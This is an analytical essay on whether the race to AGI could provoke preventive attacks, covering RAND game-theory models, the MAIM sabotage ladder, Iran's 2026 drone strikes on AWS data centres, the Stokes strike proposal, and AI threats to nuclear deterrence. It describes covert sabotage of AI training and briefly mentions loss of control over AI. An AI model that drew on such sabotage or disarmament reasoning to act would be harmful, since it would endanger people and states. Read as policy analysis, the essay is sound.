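At RAND, an American policy research organisation, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the coming of AGI might tempt states into war. They set out the variables that matter and applied them to three scenarios. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four main ones:

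- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
- how well the various means of prevention would work;
- what those means would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a conflict in which the rival makes extreme demands once it is stronger.

The first corresponds roughly to *b* and *L*, the second to *s*, and the third to *r* and *N*. The fourth affects *L*, because another country's dominance is a disaster only if that country is likely to abuse it. This is presumably why an American lead in AI alarms the Chinese government more than the British government.

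Burdette and Demelash concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The decision rule may explain why, even though the side that is losing has more to fear. A state that already has AGI has seen what it can do, so it no longer has to forecast the stakes. Its AGI might also help it plan the attack and limit the retaliation. A state that is behind would have to risk a war over something that might never happen.

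If they are right, the country ahead in AI, currently the United States, deserves closer watching than the one behind. RAND found that an attack is most likely when national leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the changes will be fast and the first mover's lead will last. Clark sees a dilemma, because officials need to know how powerful AI may become, but those who take the warning most seriously may also be the most willing to attack.

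RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Its conclusion is nearly the same, but it compares the likelihood of preventive *attacks*, whereas the first version compared the likelihood of preventive *wars*. A state could attack by sabotaging a few buildings in one night, and the victim might choose not to go to war over it. The low estimate for war therefore does not mean that an attack is equally unlikely.

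In September 2026 Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former White House official, said openly that American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including strikes on data centres, according to a South China Morning Post report quoted in the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*. The OECD incident monitor's entry on the proposal, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), notes that it was widely criticised as reckless. Stokes was talking about preparing for an extreme case and did not urge a strike now. Still, he had in mind an attack to stop China from getting AGI first, the kind Burdette and Demelash consider less likely.

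Rendall and colleagues give another reason to expect restraint, which is that officials who have never dealt with superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. In the rule's terms, *b* is close to zero for most governments most of the time. The researchers think this complacency makes preventive war less likely but also leads states to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

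On the other side, Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as evidence that a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. The crisis seems weaker evidence than they suggest. President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted. A president worried about a Chinese AI model would have much less visible evidence. That could encourage caution, but it also again raises Fearon's problem of private information. Rendall and colleagues point out that both sides might expect to win a war, and that one might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

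### Why racing might provoke an attack

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually argue that the first country to build it will dominate the rest militarily. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this premise and use it against them. If superintelligence would give its owner such power, then China and Russia have as much reason to fear an American project as the United States has to fear a Chinese one. Both have the means to attack it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and they doubt all of them:

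1. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
2. It might hide its progress. A project of this size would use so much electricity, equipment and staff that China would probably notice.
3. Its rivals might expect to win the race themselves. The race would then have to be very close, which would leave the United States no lead to spend on safety.

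If secrecy stops a rival from stealing an AI project's work, the rival may turn to force. Strict security would also tend to concentrate the project in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

Katzke and Futerman admit that attacking the United States could destroy the attacker, but they argue that a rival might expect to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. They cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is suggestive, but the players did not face the losses that could deter a real government. The argument also depends on rival governments firmly believing that superintelligence would be decisive, and CNAS found that China does not seem to be organising its AI effort around AGI. The "trap" argument is therefore a good reply to Americans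 who are certain that superintelligence will decide everything, but it is weaker as a forecast of what Beijing will do.

Both states might agree to hold back, but game theorists disagree about how hard that would be. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint too. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) Neither state gains by breaking a deal that the other is keeping, so the difficulty is in trusting the other to keep it.

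Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a more general model at RAND. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first. The winner gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk of catastrophe. When one accelerates and the other does not, the careful country has a chance *x* of winning, which is less than one half. Racing is then the best choice whatever the other side does if

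(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing although both would be better off if neither raced. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the careful country has a 25 percent chance of winning. The left side is 0.25 × 80 = 20. If the shared risk lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 20, both race. If it lowers the payoff by more, careful development by both is stable, but so is racing by both, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

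The RAND model therefore produces the trust dilemma when the shared danger is large enough. The two papers disagree more about the size of *c*, which nobody has measured, than about logic. Abraham and colleagues stress that the two governments' shared assessment of the danger is what counts, and that an agreement also requires a way for each to check on the other.

They also studied a race that lasts for many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. Restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, at least where racing is tempting to begin with. When AGI seems distant, the ordinary profits from careful development can outweigh that temptation. Suppose the advantage from racing is 20 and the shared cost is 10. If there is a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, a country that develops carefully needs to earn only about 1.1 more per round than it would by racing alone. At 50 percent,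 it needs to earn 10 more.

The paper acknowledges several limitations of its model. The two countries face identical payoffs and know all of them, and neither can gain an advantage from coming second. A bigger omission for the question of war is that neither country can attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, allows for an attack. It starts with a one-round game between the United States and China in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. It then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the game includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue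 the wrong goals.

Root's equilibrium resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), except that MAIM's advocates hope the threat of sabotage will keep the peace. None of these games can estimate the chance of war, since the modelers choose the payoffs, but they show which beliefs matter. A government that thinks AGI would be a great prize with small risks has reason to race and perhaps to attack, while one that thinks AGI could ruin both countries has reason to look for a deal.

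### Could faster progress make war less likely?

Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the RAND collection, argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. The longer this lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer faster development that is open enough for governments to follow test results and the scale of training. Once built, AGI might even calm a crisis by simulating how each side would react to a blockade or a sanction.

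Her argument depends heavily on that openness. She admits that a state that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not, and that China might prefer secrecy. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If AGI comes within a decade, as many people now expect, the murky period will be short anyway and states will have less time to build trust.

Miles Brundage objects in the same collection that speed is the danger. Competition tempts developers to cut corners on safety, and he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if others do so. He warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

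Powell's theory suggests that each view is partly right. In his model, war is caused by a rapid change in the balance between the two states, rather than by rapid progress in AI itself. If China and the United States advanced quickly but side by side, neither would have much reason to attack. Fast progress with a widening gap would be far more dangerous, and the gap between American and Chinese models seems to have widened this autumn.

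Powell also doubted that uncertainty explains every war. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s. As it learned more, it became more certain that he was someone it was unwilling to satisfy, and it went to war. More openness about AI would help if the two governments feared a lead that didn't exist, but it could confirm their fears if the lead were real and growing.

### What happened to earlier weapons programmes

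States have often feared a rival's growing strength, and some have attacked because of that fear. In 1914 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, argued that Germany should fight before Russia finished rearming in about 1917. Historians still dispute how much this fear contributed to Germany's decision to go to war. Since 1945 the closest parallels to an attack on AI have been attacks on nuclear programmes, which only partly fit the theory.

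During the American nuclear monopoly after the Second World War, a few American officers and politicians wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. According to the commitment theory, this was a good moment to attack. But the United States had only around 50 bombs in mid-1948 and did not know where all the important Soviet sites were, and the Soviet army might have responded by overrunning western Europe. American intelligence also thought the country had more time. In the summer of 1949, it considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. When the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war for the sake of peace in 1950, President Truman repudiated the idea.

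China came closer to being a target. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. The State Department's Robert Johnson then argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the drawbacks and risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided that they preferred a Chinese nuclear test to an unprovoked American strike. China tested a bomb the following month.

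Israel made the opposite choice about Iraq. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded from Iraqi sources that the attack, which had looked like a complete success, pushed Saddam Hussein from a hesitant effort into a determined secret weapons programme. An attack can therefore stop a project but speed up its replacement, and a single number for *s* cannot represent both effects.

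Israeli and American attacks on Iran in June 2025 left a similar doubt. They badly damaged Iran's main enrichment sites, and Iran retaliated with missiles. Afterwards, international inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attacks did not settle the dispute, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

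No state has started a war to destroy the nuclear programme of a rival that already had working weapons. The Soviet Union came close in 1969, during border fighting with China, when one of its diplomats asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. China had only a small arsenal, but the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying all of it, and it held back.

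Fear of nuclear retaliation can't fully explain why the United States held back, though, because neither the Soviet Union in 1948 nor China in early 1964 had a bomb. North Korea probably had none either in 1994, when the United States considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon, but the threat to Seoul from conventional artillery was a strong reason not to attack. American leaders doubted that a strike would work for long, feared a wider conventional war and, at least in China's case, thought they could tolerate a nuclear-armed rival. Israel, by contrast, attacked Iraq when it expected little retaliation and thought an Iraqi bomb might threaten its existence.

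Most of this history suggests that China and the United States would leave each other's AI projects alone, since both are much stronger than Iraq or Iran and already have nuclear weapons. But the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb because its own arsenal would still deter China from using it. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to make its own deterrent useless could not rely on deterrence in that way. It might also consider a data centre a safer target than a missile field, because attacking a data centre would not threaten the rival's ability to retaliate.

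## Sabotage and strikes on AI projects

Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a well-known proposal to use that weakness to keep the peace. It calls the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

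### How MAIM is supposed to work

A state that tries to build superintelligence first gives its rivals reason to be afraid, because it could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to spy on the project and disable it before it is finished. A government that foresees this has little reason to start. In their view, this form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already describes the position of the AI superpowers and needs no treaty as long as leaders recognise their situation.

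Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is only partly comparable to mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, a country that launches a nuclear attack expects to suffer one in return. This retaliation only has to cause harm, even if it can't undo the first attack. The main threat under MAIM is that sabotage will make an AI project fail, so it deters only if the sabotage is likely to work.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder. The right-hand column below is an inference and not part of their proposal.

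| Step | Examples | What the victim would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices and buildings | Often nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often | Breakdowns or poor results with no clear cause |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks that visibly disable data centres or power plants, deleting code | An attack, but perhaps not who made it |
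| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them | An attack, and probably the attacker |
| Wider hostilities | Strikes on many data centres, threats to things unrelated to AI | Something close to war |

They expect the lower steps to be enough and call physical attacks "likely unnecessary". They also doubt that a state could escape the threat by putting its chips underground. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in.

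They admit that MAIM would need upkeep, and recommend several measures:

- Each side should make its steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the opening of a war.
- States should improve their ability to hack AI projects, so that they have less need of missiles.
- Companies should build large data centres far from cities.
- Governments should agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.
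- Inspections should help states to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. AI inspectors might eventually do this without revealing any secrets.
- States should keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, because MAIM assumes that everyone with dangerous AI is rational.

The standoff is meant to delay superintelligence while governments work out how to check on each other, not to last for decades.

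### When would a rival attack?

The target of a threat has to know what to avoid. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat must also come with a promise not to carry it out if the target complies, because someone who expects to be shot anyway has no reason to stop. A ban on nuclear tests meets these requirements fairly well, because governments can define a test and seismometers can detect most of them.

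For AI, the most natural line to draw is at what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if the whole team sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. But the line is blurry. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and nobody knows whether a rival should start to worry at 50, 90 or 100 percent.

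Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, objects to MAIM largely because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others. If he is right in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, there will be no single moment when one country is about to gain a decisive advantage, and so no obvious moment to attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* partly addresses the lack of an agreed line. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk, so MAIM doesn't strictly need an agreed line. This may make governments more careful, but it also undermines the assurance that Schelling thought deterrence required, because a state that holds back can't be sure that its rivals will leave it alone. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and list the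 setting of thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no tidy technical solution.

Even if the line were clear, a rival would have to know when someone had crossed it. In an earlier essay with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, Mazarr doubted that intelligence on AI progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Spying on AI companies may be easier than he, Rehman and Mueller assumed. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo described a study circulated in the Trump White House that found all the big new American data centres were open to Chinese spies. But stolen information still has to be interpreted correctly. The United States had years of inspections and surveillance of Iraq to draw on, yet in 2003 it invaded over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

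False alarms are a particular problem when the thing one is looking for is rare. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is on the verge of superintelligence this year. Suppose too that intelligence agencies would notice a real breakthrough 90 percent of the time, and would wrongly report one 10 percent of the time. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 percent.

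Even if agencies were right nine times out of ten, two in three of their alarms would be false. The inputs to this calculation are invented, and real agencies would look for confirmation before acting. An alarm this unreliable might justify more spying, or even some covert hacking, but it would be far too weak to justify a missile strike.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The RAND critics point out that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could probably block the attack, so MAIM may reward whoever moves fastest. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that rivals would act well before a project was complete. But rivals that acted earlier would have less evidence to go on. The critics fear that the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

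### Would an attack work?

The model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It disabled about 1,000 centrifuges, and Iran recovered within about a year. The attack delayed Iran's enrichment without starting a war, which is roughly what MAIM's supporters hope sabotage would do to AI projects.

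Sabotage of AI training can be hard to detect because so much goes wrong anyway. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. A nervous government could mistake ordinary failures like these for sabotage and retaliate. Sabotage that the victim never notices can delay a project, but it can't deter anyone. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore depends on governments believing that their rivals can sabotage them, even though they see few examples of it.

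A strike on a data centre can interrupt training, but a finished model is a file, and its owner can keep copies in many places. An attacker who waited for proof that a model was dangerous might destroy the data centre while copies of the model survived elsewhere. The owner would still need many chips to run the model on a large scale, so the strike would have some effect, though much less than one a few months earlier.

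### The claim that only nuclear weapons would do

Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller think MAIM's threat is not credible. They think neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

If that is true, the escalation ladder has no effective step between hacking and nuclear attack. A government that has tried spying and hacking without stopping a rival's project would have to give up or use nuclear weapons. If everyone expects it to give up, its threat deters nobody, and if everyone expects it to go on, MAIM is a threat of nuclear attack over a software project. Of the objections to MAIM, this one has the most direct consequences for weapons of mass destruction.

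A nuclear attack on data centres would also shorten the path to catastrophe. In the five-link version of that path, a limited strike has to become a threat to the victim's armed forces or regime. Hundreds of nuclear explosions would pose that threat immediately. The victim's leaders would have minutes to respond and no way of knowing that the attacker meant to stop at data centres.

Whether the claim is true depends on what the attack is meant to achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues want to disable particular dangerous projects, and they note that most AI computing power is in large data centres. A single very large training run may depend on a few sites, which conventional weapons could wreck. Holding back a whole country's AI industry for years would take a much larger attack, one that destroyed most of the large data centres, and probably some chip factories, faster than the victim could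 replace them.

An attacker's chance of stopping a project falls quickly as the number of sites grows. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each site, and the project can continue from any that survive, the chance of complete success is 0.95ⁿ for *n* sites. That is 60 percent for ten sites and 0.6 percent for a hundred. The calculation assumes that each strike is independent and that one surviving site is enough, so it understates the chances of an attacker who only wants to delay the project. Still, it shows why dispersal is a good defence. Mazarr recommends dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure in his alternative to MAIM, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave it exposed.

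It also depends on who attacks. American bombers and cruise missiles could reach many sites in China, though air defences would stop some of them. China has few conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland, and most of its missiles with enough range carry nuclear warheads. The RAND claim therefore looks stronger for a Chinese attack than for an American one. This is a problem for MAIM, because China is behind in AI and so has more reason to threaten sabotage.

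China could also rely on hacking, at which it is very good, or smuggle in small drones, as Ukraine did before its attack on Russia's bombers in 2025. But Ukraine hit a handful of airbases, not hundreds of sites. Another option is long-range missiles with conventional warheads, which the Pentagon has said China may be developing. American officers tracking one of these in flight could not be sure that it wasn't nuclear.

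Hendrycks and colleagues also reply that a state could threaten something other than AI. A government that can't reach its rival's data centres might be able to reach the rival's satellites, ships or overseas bases. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also turn a dispute about one technology into a general military confrontation, which is the top of their escalation ladder.

The advice to build data centres in remote places has a similar drawback. It would save many lives in a strike, but the nuclear powers also keep missiles in remote places. Microsoft has data centres in Cheyenne, Wyoming, next to a base that operates nuclear missiles. Inner Mongolia has one of China's largest AI data centres and one of its new missile silo fields. Those two are probably hundreds of kilometres apart, but an officer with ten minutes to interpret a radar track might still mistake an attack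 on the data centre for an attack on the silos.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI's analysts believe this was the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure.

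All three Amazon data centers that Iran attacked in the UAE and Bahrain went offline. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Fortune). The US military also uses Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and ran Claude on it for some intelligence work, but nobody has said publicly whether the strikes affected military computing.

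Iran's semi-official Fars news agency said Iran had hit the Bahrain site deliberately, to find out what part such centres play in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". This conflicts with RUSI's account of stray debris. Tasnim, another Iranian agency, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

RUSI thinks Iran very probably meant to hit the sites in the Emirates, but very probably did not know whether the American or Israeli military was using them. Its analysts suggest Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, warn America's supporters and disrupt daily life. These aims have little to do with stopping anyone from building advanced AI.

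Iran's strikes show that cheap drones can put a data centre out of action, and even less force may be enough. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Kahn quotes, noted that an attacker can take a site offline by destroying some of its chillers, the machines that keep the computers cool. This somewhat weakens the RAND critics' argument, because a country with many drones and a way of getting them close could hit many such targets without nuclear weapons.

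But a project can continue after one of its sites is shut down. AWS told its customers to move their work to other regions, and ordinary cloud services can move fairly easily. A large training run would be harder to move because it needs tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast links. The run could lose months if the chips were destroyed, or days if only the cooling failed.

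In the decision rule for preventive attacks, the Gulf strikes are some evidence about *s*, the chance that an attack works, but almost none about *r*, the chance of nuclear retaliation. The Emirates and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons. The United States does, but it was already at war with Iran, so we cannot separate its reaction to the loss of some data centres from everything else it was doing. The data centres were also on foreign soil. A peacetime attack on an American laboratory's main training site in Texas would be very different.

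The strikes' effect on the law of war may last longer. The law lets an army attack a civilian building that also serves the enemy's forces, but only if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. RUSI's analysts explain that outsiders can't tell who is using a commercial data centre, because cloud companies don't publish customer lists or say where each customer's work runs. Outsiders would have the same difficulty with an AI data centre that trained a commercial model one month and a military one the next.

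The strikes also made one of MAIM's conditions harder to meet. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to protect their data centres with missile defences, and few governments will accept that after seeing what happened in the Gulf. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, suggested after the strikes that data centres in the Middle East might need such defences. He was thinking of attacks like Iran's, but defences that stop Iranian drones could also make sabotage by China more difficult. The problem will grow if American companies keep building in the region. The planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI site outside the United States, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

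### The row over bombing Chinese data centres

On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security published *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes. The public summary recommends that the US government hold an exercise on when and how it could intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI, prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and set up diplomatic channels with China about AI. The summary does not mention military strikes.

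The summary contains a good argument against them. Stokes expects the rivalry to pass through four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and finally both do. But he warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A president might then be unable to tell whether China was on the cusp of AGI or had built it months ago, which is Mazarr's objection in another form.

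The full report goes further, judging by journalists' quotations from it. Guancha, a nationalist Chinese news site, reports in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) that its options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before the AGI exists. Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. But he wrote that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", in a passage quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*.

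The row began a week later, after Stokes told the online event on 3 September that American agencies should prepare for such measures. Some of the coverage treated preparing for a decision as if the decision had already been made. The headline of *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), on the German technology site WinFuture, described a crazy proposal for the United States to bomb China's AGI data centres.

William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that any strike would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He thought it would be extremely reckless to bomb data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future. His objection is hard to answer because a preventive attack always rests on a forecast, and forecasts about AGI are unusually poor.

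In China, Guancha accused Stokes of using a technology that doesn't yet exist as an excuse to attack civilian infrastructure. It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said that openly discussing such strikes would still damage relations. In Kankan News' *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Shanghai AI researcher Peng Jiahao attributed the idea to American anxiety.

The most alarming reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run Global Times. He said that if the United States attacked Chinese data centres, China would retaliate beyond the Asia-Pacific by firing missiles at the American homeland, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Hu is known for belligerent remarks and doesn't speak for the government. Chinese leaders might well choose something milder, but they would be under pressure to respond visibly,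 and an American planner could not count on them to limit their retaliation to destroying a data centre in return.

Under MAIM, the United States would have to accept that China might sabotage an American bid for superintelligence, just as America might sabotage a Chinese one. Stokes's scenario, by contrast, is about how to stop China. A country that races ahead while planning to bomb anyone who catches up is seeking a monopoly, which MAIM is meant to prevent. Chinese officials who read about the plan would have good reason to hide their best AI work and spread it over more sites, leaving the United States with worse intelligence and more targets to hit.

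## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Governments have long hidden and dispersed their nuclear weapons, and some people have more recently suggested doing the same with data centres. A country that loses an AI project to a rival's attack can still retaliate with its nuclear weapons, which gives its leaders some reason to stay calm. Leaders who expect to lose the weapons themselves may fire them while they still can, disperse them in a hurry, or let junior officers or machines decide when to launch. Any of these would make nuclear war more likely, even if the rival never meant to attack.

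Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that whether nuclear deterrence survives AGI matters more than who builds AGI first. If it survives, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If it doesn't, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because nuclear states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

James Fearon, whose bargaining theory underlies much of the debate about preventive war, expects deterrence to survive. He argues this in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. His main example is North Korea, whose nuclear weapons protect it from countries with much larger economies. Before 1945, a country as weak as North Korea would have needed a powerful protector. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer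 another.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the opposite. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that a state a couple of years ahead in superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. He thinks a lead of months might be enough. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people while killing tens of thousands. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is poor evidence that a nuclear power could be disarmed.

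Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its rivals without disabling their nuclear deterrents, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance. To get a monopoly, a state would have to find its rival's hidden weapons, stop the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other signals, so navies mainly have to listen for submarines in a huge, noisy ocean. In a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy said that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because they have such difficulty detecting each other.

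An attacker would have to find every submarine on patrol, track them all, and destroy them at almost the same moment. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. AI might help by combining faint clues, such as sounds, magnetic disturbances and wakes visible from satellites. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could make satellites and underwater drones cheap enough to watch the oceans almost continuously.

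A navy can respond with decoys, jamming and quieter submarines. It can also keep its submarines in home waters and guard them there, as Russia and China tend to do. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested putting missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior and Baikal, where enemy vessels cannot follow.

Some submarines are easier to track than others. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well, though never well enough to destroy them all. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open Atlantic. China's missile submarines have similar weaknesses today. Analysts generally consider them noisier than American ones, and they must pass between islands to reach the open Pacific.

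Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick predicts that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. Such forecasts are difficult because research could speed up. In a thought experiment in a paper on international security, OpenAI supposes that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the earlier pace, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. This possibility helps explain why navies worry about advances in sensing decades ahead.

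### Mobile launchers

Russia, China and North Korea also carry missiles on large lorries, which can hide in tunnels or forests and move at night. These are probably easier for AI to find than submarines. American satellites and other sensors already collect more data than human analysts can study, and AI is good at tasks like picking out a known type of vehicle in millions of images. AI would only have to narrow a lorry's location to a small area, which an attacker could then bombard with nuclear warheads. An attacker would need fewer warheads if AI could narrow the area further.

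A launcher that has been found may move before a missile arrives. The area it could have reached grows with the square of its speed, at least on open ground, so doubling its speed forces the attacker to cover four times the area. Other simple defences include the nets over roads and dummy launchers that Lalwani mentions. In a crisis a state could also blind the enemy's satellites, though the enemy might well take that as the start of an attack.

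AI can also help the side that is hiding its forces. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, describes how both armies in Ukraine use decoys that imitate the heat and radar signatures of real equipment. More advanced AI could insert false images into a satellite feed or run underwater drones that behave like submarines. Edward Geist of RAND argues that no computer could reliably combine all the data needed for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy thinks the problem is very hard but is unsure whether it is impossible.

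### Command systems

A government that loses contact with its weapons may be unable to use them, even if they all survive. Winter-Levy thinks AI could most plausibly threaten command systems through hacking, though he finds the defences against it hard to assess. American nuclear command depends on many separate systems, with counts ranging from 150 to 250. Some are old, some are in the air or in space, and many have backups.

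An attacker would need to get into enough of these systems to stop every launch order, and stay undetected until it attacked. It could not test its software on the real network, because a failed test might look like the start of a war. Pimpale doubts anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, but he thinks AI like Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws, could help confuse or delay them.

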